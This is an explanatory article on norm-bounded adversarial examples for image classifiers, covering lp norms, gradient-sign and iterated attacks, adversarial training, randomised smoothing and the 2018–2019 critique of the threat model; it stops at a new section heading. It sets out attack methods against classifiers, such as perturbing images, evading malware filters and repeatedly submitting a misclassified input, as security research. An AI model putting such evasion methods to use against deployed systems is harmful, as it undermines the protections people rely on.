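# Why academic research on norm-bounded adversarial examples continued after its relevance was questioned

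## What norm-bounded adversarial examples are and how they became a standard problem

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. An adversarial example is norm-bounded if the size of the change, measured by a mathematical norm, must stay within a fixed limit. Since 2014, researchers have published many papers on how classifiers fail under such limits and how to train classifiers that resist such attacks. Starting in 2018, prominent researchers, including one who had helped to set up the problem, argued that it describes almost no attack on a real system, but papers on it still appear in late 2026.

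### Images, norms and budgets

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. A perturbation is another list of 3,072 numbers, each of which the attacker adds to the corresponding number in the image.

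An lp norm boils a perturbation δ down to a single number, its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. As p grows, the largest change increasingly determines the result, and in the limit the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l0 norm, which isn't strictly a norm despite its name, counts the pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, listed these three as the widely used measures and added that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

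The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. If an attacker turns one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white, the l0 norm of the change, counted in pixels, is 1. The l-infinity norm is also 1, the largest possible value, and the l2 norm is √3, or about 1.73. If the attacker instead changes all 3,072 values in the image by 8/255, roughly 3% of the brightness range, the l0 norm is 1,024 and the l-infinity norm is only 0.031. The l2 norm is 1.74, almost the same as for the single pixel, even though this change is faint and covers the whole image.

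The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. For CIFAR-10, the usual choice became 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight of the 256 levels used in image files.

A budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who test defences, sets out these parts. The attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but in many papers can send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. White-box access became the default because a defence that works only while its design stays secret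 is fragile, a principle cryptographers have accepted since the nineteenth century. White-box testing is also more informative, since a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse doesn't hold.

Robust accuracy is the score that all this leads up to. Ideally it would be the share of test inputs that a classifier f labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

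$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\big]$$

Checking every permitted δ is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attack they know and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

### Two discoveries in 2013

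*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evading classifiers back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of the field, still corrects the common belief that the subject began in 2014 with image classifiers.

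In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy for disguising malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of them against a nonlinear classifier. They guessed that the nonlinearity gave protection. Biggio and Roli recount asking what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier from the start. Such an attack could use an existing tool, the gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's output changes as each input value rises.

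Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, turned this into an algorithm. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for "malicious" and x⁰ the file the attacker starts with. The attacker looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

by stepping repeatedly down the gradient and, whenever a step goes beyond the distance limit, moving back to the boundary. The classifiers they attacked counted keywords in the PDF file. Since it is hard to delete things from a PDF without breaking it, they allowed the attacker only to add keywords, and the distance was the number added. A linear classifier missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who didn't have the classifier, and had to train a substitute on 100 samples, did only slightly worse. As a visual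 demonstration they also perturbed a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7".

Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance limit should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. In the PDF experiment it did, at least roughly, because it capped the number of keywords the attacker could insert.

The second discovery came from people who weren't studying attackers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They asked for the smallest change r, in l2, that would make a network assign a chosen label l to an image x:

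$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected that changing a network's classification would require visible changes to the object or its background. But the changes they found were almost invisible, and the search succeeded for every sample and network they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

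Szegedy and colleagues also found that the perturbations transfer between models. Images they had distorted to defeat one MNIST classifier completely also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Transfer later became the basis of many black-box attacks, because an attacker can build a perturbation on their own model and then use it against someone else's. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining it while helping to write the paper, and now prefers a broader meaning in which the input needn't be a small modification of anything.

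### Why small changes add up

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arose from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions.

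Take a linear score over a CIFAR-10 image, s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each of the 3,072 values, and let a positive score mean "cat". A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to move each one by exactly ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every term of the sum then pulls the same way, and with n values and a mean absolute weight of m the score drops by

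$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

With ε = 8/255, m = 0.01 and n = 3,072, the score drops by about 0.96. Each value contributes only a tiny part of that drop, and no pixel visibly changes. But if the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, an image that started at s = 0.5, a 62% probability of "cat", ends at −0.46, or 39%, and is no longer labeled "cat".

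Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. With all the weights 0.01 in size, the score typically shifts by about 0.017. The worst-case shift is √n times larger, which is 55 times here.

That ratio shows why dimension matters. The formula εmn grows in proportion to n, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the same weights would give a shift of 47. Realistically, the weights would be smaller with so many inputs. If they shrink as 1/√n, the effect of random noise stays constant, but the worst-case effect still grows as √n. For the larger image, the worst-case effect is 388 times the random one, even though the l-infinity norm of the perturbation hasn't changed.

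A deep network isn't a linear function, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They conjectured that an attack that is exact for a linear model would also seriously reduce a deep network's accuracy. This was easy to test, and researchers went on to use the test as a tool.

### From one gradient step to adversarial training

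Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method. The attacker feeds the image x with its true label y into the network and computes the loss J, the quantity that training tries to make small. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, then gives the slope of the loss for every input value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

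$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The attack ignores the size of the slopes because the l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value less than the maximum doesn't allow another to move more. The attack requires only one gradient computation. Its best-known example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change of 0.007 per value, "gibbon" with 99.3%. On MNIST, with a much larger limit of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

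A fast attack also made adversarial training practical. This defence trains a model on perturbed inputs computed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version, but their search for such inputs was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new one-step examples throughout training and gave them half the weight in the loss. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, which is roughly what one would expect from the linear argument.

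The weakness of the one-step attack is that it measures the slopes only once, at the original image, and a network's slopes change along the way. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who were testing adversarial examples in the physical world (the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the work), replaced the single large step with several small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

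L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget. For l-infinity, the projection clips each colour value to the allowed range. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. Four upward steps take it to 108, a fifth would take it to 110, and clipping returns it to 108. If the slope has changed sign at the altered image, the next step lowers the value to 106. The one-step attack cannot make this correction. Biggio and Roli note that this method was a rediscovery, because the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers had already combined gradient steps with projection.

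Stronger attacks soon showed that earlier evaluations had been too weak. Defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built new attacks for the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The defence had stopped the older attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Researchers came to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

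Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for a given image and set of parameters. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the average loss on these perturbed images low. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two for each batch of images, first running the iterated attack against the current network from a random starting point within the budget, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

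This approach could have failed because the inner problem has many local maxima. If a few had much higher loss than the rest, a network trained against the ones the attack found could seem more robust than it was. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than this one. They acknowledged that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated maxima that gradient steps fail to reach. It was also unclear whether the gradient at the attacker's solution is the right direction for adjusting the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that it is when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss still fell steadily during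 training.

Later papers started from the CIFAR-10 results. Ordinary training took a network of this design to 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps per batch gave 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", and later defences have improved on it. Even so, robustness continued to come with lower clean accuracy, and the score continued to depend on the strength of the attack.

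A certified defence removes that dependence. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that, for a given input, no perturbation within the budget changes the output, whichever algorithm an attacker might invent. One method that scales to large images is randomised smoothing. In the notation of *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), it replaces a classifier F by

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[F(x+\eta)=c],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

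G adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and takes a majority vote of the resulting labels. If the majority is large enough, a small shift of the image can't overturn it, and we can calculate an l2 radius within which the label must stay the same. The guarantee is statistical because the vote is estimated by sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of the bound and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs in 1,000 classes, for perturbations with an l2 norm below 0.5. Changing just one colour value of one pixel by half its range is enough to reach that limit. The certificate covers only the norm and radius it names. Since a label can stay the same and still be wrong, certified accuracy counts only the inputs on which the label is also correct.

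### Why researchers settled on this game

By 2018, defence papers had converged on a standard problem in which the attacker receives a random input from the data distribution and may add any perturbation whose lp norm is at most ε. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the literature and found this problem in well over fifty papers.

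Norm-bounded adversarial examples appealed to researchers partly because they can be labeled automatically. Scoring a classifier on an input requires knowing the correct label. A real attacker can submit any image, and only a human can label an arbitrary image, which takes time and money. Goodfellow explains the limit on perturbation size as a way to avoid this problem. If the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows, the original label still applies, and a computer can score the whole test. For example, a twenty-step attack on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 requires 200,000 gradient computations but no human labeling.

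On this account, the budget was meant to test as much of the input space as possible, not to capture what people can't see. Goodfellow therefore wanted ε to be as large as it could be without changing the class. He argued for l-infinity on the same grounds, using a comparison of MNIST digits that left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In l2, the closest two digits of different classes were a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart, while random noise that left a 4 perfectly recognisable moved it by 4.8. An l2 budget large enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In l-infinity, the noise was the smaller change, measuring 0.3, while no two digits of different classes were closer than 0.76.

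The rules also made claims about defences precise enough to refute, which mattered a great deal in a field where most published defences were failing within months. Carlini and colleagues stressed that without a threat model, a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. If researchers claim that a defence is robust to l2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5, an adversarial example of norm 1.4 breaks it. An example that is large in l2 but small in some other norm doesn't, though it may still be instructive.

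Results were also easy to compare, since separate groups could each report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a reader could rank them. Mądry and colleagues released their code and publicly challenged others to attack their models. Such releases became common, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits them with the wide adoption of white-box testing, since anyone could download a defence and try to break it. The problem was simple to state, and attackers kept breaking new defences. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in the two years before their survey.

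In the PDF experiments, the distance limit was an estimate of what an attacker could do. In the standard problem, it was used to ensure that the right answer was known, and most defence papers didn't discuss whether any attacker would stay within it. By 2018, Goodfellow was describing the game as a tool for basic research that did not model real-world security.

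## The argument that the standard problem does not describe real attacks

Many of the papers that defended classifiers against norm-bounded perturbations gave security as their reason. In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that if a defence is supposed to make a system more secure, someone should be able to name the system and an attacker of it who would keep to the rules of the standard problem. They looked for such a case and didn't find one.

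Critics who question the standard problem's relevance dispute each of its rules, from the random starting image to the lp norm, for different reasons, some much stronger than others.

### What an attacker is free to do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the classifier, from the most restricted to the least.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
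|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
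| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

An attacker's changes do not always need to be subtle. Someone pirating a boxing match has to get the stream past software that compares it with the copyrighted one. The viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with odd cropping, a large border or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight. People already pirate streams in these ways. Similarly, someone who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them has to evade an automatic filter. The victim must stay recognisable, but nobody who sees the picture will compare it with an original.

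The standard problem comes closest to the first row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues found many cases in which a less visible change would help an attacker, for example by giving them deniability or more time before anyone notices, but invisibility was not a hard requirement in any of them. An attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different image.

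Five people searched for such a system and didn't find one, which doesn't prove that none exists. They describe their own scenarios as sketches and a "cursory step" towards a proper analysis. They respond that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should have to supply at least one good example. The defence papers they surveyed mentioned real systems only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length. Incident records and surveys of practitioners are better evidence of what attackers do than scenarios are.

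Gilmer and colleagues also exempt older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. Some of that work used norms too, and they accept one spam study's limit on the number of changes because the study gave a realistic reason for it. So they object to limits that nobody has tied to an attacker's costs or abilities.

### Stop signs, malware and faces

When defence papers did name an application, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the standard rules fit it and whether an attacker would use adversarial perturbations at all to achieve their goal there.

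The favourite example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker can put any sticker or scratch on the sign, and the best-known physical attack of this kind used changes that were far from subtle. That attack also took a lot of expertise, while anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it over, and knocking it over works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to handle a missed stop sign safely anyway, because signs blow down in the wind and some junctions that should have one don't. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs slightly worse isn't obviously an improvement.

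In at least two papers on defending malware classifiers, researchers had trained networks to withstand a limited number of changes to the features extracted from a program. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly drawn malicious file and count changes to the defender's feature list. The malware author writes the whole program and only needs it to run and do its damage. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it, which changes nearly everything a classifier might look at.

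Of their examples, they took face recognition most seriously. In the usual scenario, an attacker wears specially printed glasses to pass as a particular person with access to a building. If there is a guard, a good prosthetic disguise works better because it fools the guard too. They found a different scenario more compelling, in which a group of banned people tries to get any one member inside. Each can choose any disguise that looks like an uncovered face, and there is no fixed photograph to measure a distance from.

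The comparison of effort is persuasive for physical objects, which an attacker can knock over. It is weaker for purely digital systems, where the critique depends on the attacker's freedom to choose inputs outside the norm bound.

Gilmer and colleagues found that training a model against small changes did not protect it against larger ones. They tested the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. They left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and let the attacker change the background freely. Every digit stayed readable, but the model's accuracy under attack was 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six tries to cause an error. Raising the budget wouldn't have helped, because the background changes were so large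 in every lp norm that a budget big enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

### Distance and perception

Even if some attacker did need to go unnoticed, the standard problem would probably describe that attacker badly, because there is good evidence that lp distance doesn't track what people notice.

If a picture has a sharp vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, a person would hardly notice it being shifted one pixel to the right. But the shift changes the pixels along the edge from 255 to 0, which is the largest change possible and about 32 times a budget of 8. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-sized images that slight shifts and rotations had turned into adversarial examples. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed,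 at least one by 0.87 of the full range, and the l2 distance was at least 15.83. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of only 1.74.

Such changes are also easy to find. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog essay on the critique, cites a test in which the worst of ten random shifts and rotations reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72%. The essay compares the literature to a careful search for a key under a streetlight when the key is somewhere else.

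An image can be far from the original in lp distance and still look the same. Sharif and colleagues tested whether an image can also be close in lp distance and look different, in three online studies with 399 participants. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, and a second saw ordinary adversarial examples that fooled a network. The third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well as the network. A member of the team made these changes to the digits by hand in a photo editor, while for CIFAR-10 an algorithm searched for perturbations that damaged the picture's visible structure. The table shows the share of images that participants labeled correctly.

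| Norm | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l0 result is the most striking because an attacker who may edit one pixel in twenty can leave a digit readable or turn it into a different one, and both changes can have the same l0 norm. The CIFAR-10 results call for more caution because the limits were generous. An l-infinity change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also measured whether people gave the right label, which is a coarser measure than whether people noticed a change.

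In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) directly measured how strong a perturbation had to be for people to notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. Sixty-eight people took part, and the analysis included the 42 who passed every attention check.

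The design allowed them to test every lp norm at once. If a perturbation changes s values, each by the same amount a, its norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount are equally large for every p. If any lp norm described perception, people would start to notice both at the same strength. Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture, scattering the pixels at random in one version and placing them around the eyes in the other. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at a strength of 62 (on a scale that stopped at 128) and the changes around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can account for that gap, because lp norms ignore where the pixels are. Three alternatives, including a standard index of structural similarity and distances inside a neural network, didn't fit the data either.

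Sen and colleagues also looked at why researchers used these norms. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks this way, and each of the 27 had over a hundred citations. About half of the 27 used the norms because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang likewise report in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers typically choose p without systematically studying how it affects the look of a perturbation.

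These objections don't address the better reason for the norm. Goodfellow had defended the budget as a way to know the right label without asking a person. That requires only that the change never alter the right label, whether or not anyone can see the change.

### Changes within the budget that alter the right answer

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that do the reverse, altering the true label but not the model's answer. In one of their images, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes of that size still reads it as a 3.

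To build such an image, the attack takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training set for digits of other classes. It shifts and rotates each of these slightly, which doesn't change what digit it is, and keeps the one closest to the 8. If that is a 3, the attack moves the 8 towards it as far as the budget allows. The l0 version groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters, to change as few pixels as possible.

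Whether this works depends on how people see the images, so Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed them to 40 human labellers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a fuller version of the same work. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label different from the original. The l0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The automatic l-infinity attack succeeded on 21% of digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and on 37% when the limit was 0.4. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of these alterations succeeded.

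Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the images to which people had given a new label. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained for that budget never did. At 0.4, the undefended network predicted the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget.

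They also tested a certified defence. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no perturbation up to 0.4 could make the model give a label other than the original. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it matched the human labels on only 63%. It matched the human labels on 12% of the digits altered by hand, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model will keep the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

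Goodfellow's case for l-infinity rested on a measured gap of at least 0.76 between MNIST digits of different classes. The measurement covered only digits in the dataset, which are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large collection of such digits might not contain their own images, which people can still read.

Could a better-chosen budget avoid the problem? For an image x with label y, let O(x) be the label people would give it, and consider the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class:

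$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\ne y,\ x+\delta\ \text{still recognisable}\}$$

If the budget is larger than ε\*(x), a perfectly robust model has to mislabel that nearest image. If it is smaller, the model may still fail on images that are further away but haven't changed class, such as a noisy or shifted copy. Avoiding both problems requires a distance under which all images of a class lie closer to each other than to anything outside it. But such a distance would solve the classification task, because a classifier could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

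The force of this objection depends on the budget. MNIST budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. For natural images they cite smaller effects. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, and perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. They suspect that defences trained at 32/255 already ignore too much. None of these results covers 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the original label probably does hold. But MNIST models trained with budgets below 0.1 already did worse than an undefended model on the altered digits, so a small budget doesn't entirely remove the side effect.

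### The test-set attack

The remaining rule is that the attacker receives a random starting image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to perturb it, and can instead submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. They call this the test-set attack. Twitter users with no special knowledge of machine learning were doing roughly this to a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog.

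Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, added a second step, in which the attacker repeats the mistake for as long as the classifier stays in use. If the classifier errs on a share r of ordinary images, the first error takes 1/r tries on average. Over m queries the error rate under attack is then

$$\tilde r = \frac{m-1/r}{m}$$

If a classifier is 98% accurate (r = 2%), an attacker needs about 50 tries to find an input it misclassifies. An attacker with 10,000 queries can then submit that same input for the remaining 9,950, so the classifier gets about 99.5% of the queries wrong.

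A norm-bounded defence doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker never adds a perturbation. It often makes the attack easier, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on clean images, so the attacker would need about 21 tries on average to find an error. Their adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate, which reduces that to about 8. A certificate doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that small perturbations won't change the label, even if the label is wrong.

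Robust accuracy averages over starting images and takes the worst case only over perturbations, so it does not measure how well a model holds up when the attacker also chooses the image. Tramèr calls this an "expectimax" game in *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning* and asks what happens if a model is 99% accurate and the adversary always picks from the other 1%.

Goodfellow describes the attack's limits. It suits an attacker who will accept any error. One who needs a particular wrong label among k classes has to search roughly k times as long, which is about 500 tries in the CIFAR-10 example. In speech recognition, the output is a whole sentence, and there are so many possible sentences that the attack hardly works. The attacker must also be able to fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Someone who uploads doctored images from anonymous accounts can keep trying, but someone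 who walks up to a guarded door in printed glasses may be arrested on the first attempt. In the second case, an average over starting points is informative because it estimates what share of people could get through with the right glasses. Most of the protection that the guard provides disappears if the attacker can buy the same system and practise at home.

### Where Gilmer and Goodfellow disagree

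Goodfellow co-authored the 2018 critique but disagreed with part of it in a passage under his own name. His co-authors wanted researchers to reduce both errors on ordinary test data and the total volume of inputs that a model gets wrong. They proposed testing models on kinds of transformation held back from training, such as rotations or lines drawn across the image, which they considered a more reliable measure than the worst case within a norm. For security work, they wanted researchers to start every paper by considering a real system and who might attack it.

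Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method finds a single point near each image, so the errors it finds occupy no volume, yet any attacker can compute them. He thought it mattered more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He also wanted researchers to estimate how often an attacker will be present and use that estimate to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was worth using only if attackers who kept to the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model withstood attacks better than the undefended one but was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

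The disagreement had sharpened by 2019. According to Goodfellow, lowering the error rate does not protect a classifier from an attacker who finds an input it gets wrong and submits that input repeatedly. To keep the error rate under attack to 5% over 10,000 queries, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. He doubted that any classifier could reach that rate on many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous. Adding randomness to the model helps only partly, since an attacker can look for an input on which it is wrong more than half the time.

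He concluded that a deployed model has to keep changing. To show that a changing model can do something no fixed model can, he described a toy classifier that stores every input it has seen and declines to answer when one comes back. The attacker can no longer repeat a mistake, and the error rate falls back to r or below. He readily acknowledged that this would be hopeless as a product. A spam filter built this way would decline to classify a legitimate email if a second person forwarded it. An attacker could also get around the defense by adding a little noise to each copy of an input or, with access to the model, by collecting thousands of different mistakes in advance.

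The better remedy depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% means the attacker must try 100 images instead of 50. This is no obstacle if a script submits them, but it is a serious one if each attempt takes place in front of a guard. Neither remedy requires higher robust accuracy at 8/255. Goodfellow still thought adversarial training and certified defences were useful for handling inputs that differ from the training data, and he expected a complete solution to need that ability too.

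### How far the critique reaches

Most of these premises matter only for security. A scientist who studies small perturbations to learn how networks represent images isn't trying to stop an attacker, so it doesn't matter that knocking over a stop sign is easier or that the test-set attack works. The evidence on perception matters only to those who claim that the norm measures what people see. However, perturbations that change an image's true label undermine the score for any purpose once the budget is large enough to allow them.

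Gilmer and colleagues made a similar distinction. They excluded work motivated by generalisation or biological vision from their criticism, and suggested that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. In a footnote, Goodfellow added that such research might later matter for security if it exposes basic shortcomings of deep networks. The group also accepted that someone might yet find a realistic case for lp robustness, and situations in which small changes matter to an attacker have since emerged. Jacobsen and colleagues still called robustness within a norm a useful benchmark task, even though they had broken defences built for it.

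One of Gilmer and colleagues' complaints also applies to the science. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the lp problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would also work on harder problems. By 2018 the best methods trained models directly on the score, and according to Gilmer and colleagues, these methods didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Researchers can justify a proxy problem that has no real attacker, but this is much harder if its solutions don't transfer.

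Goodfellow returned to the subject in May 2019 in an invited talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples*, at a workshop on safe machine learning. He had expected researchers to solve the norm-bounded game quickly. He still thought it useful, but did not regard it as the real task. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) records that he argued for dynamic defences instead. Tramèr later cited the talk on a slide where he asked whether lp robustness was an "over-studied toy problem" and put the number of papers since 2015 at more than a thousand.

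## The argument for keeping it as a scientific test problem

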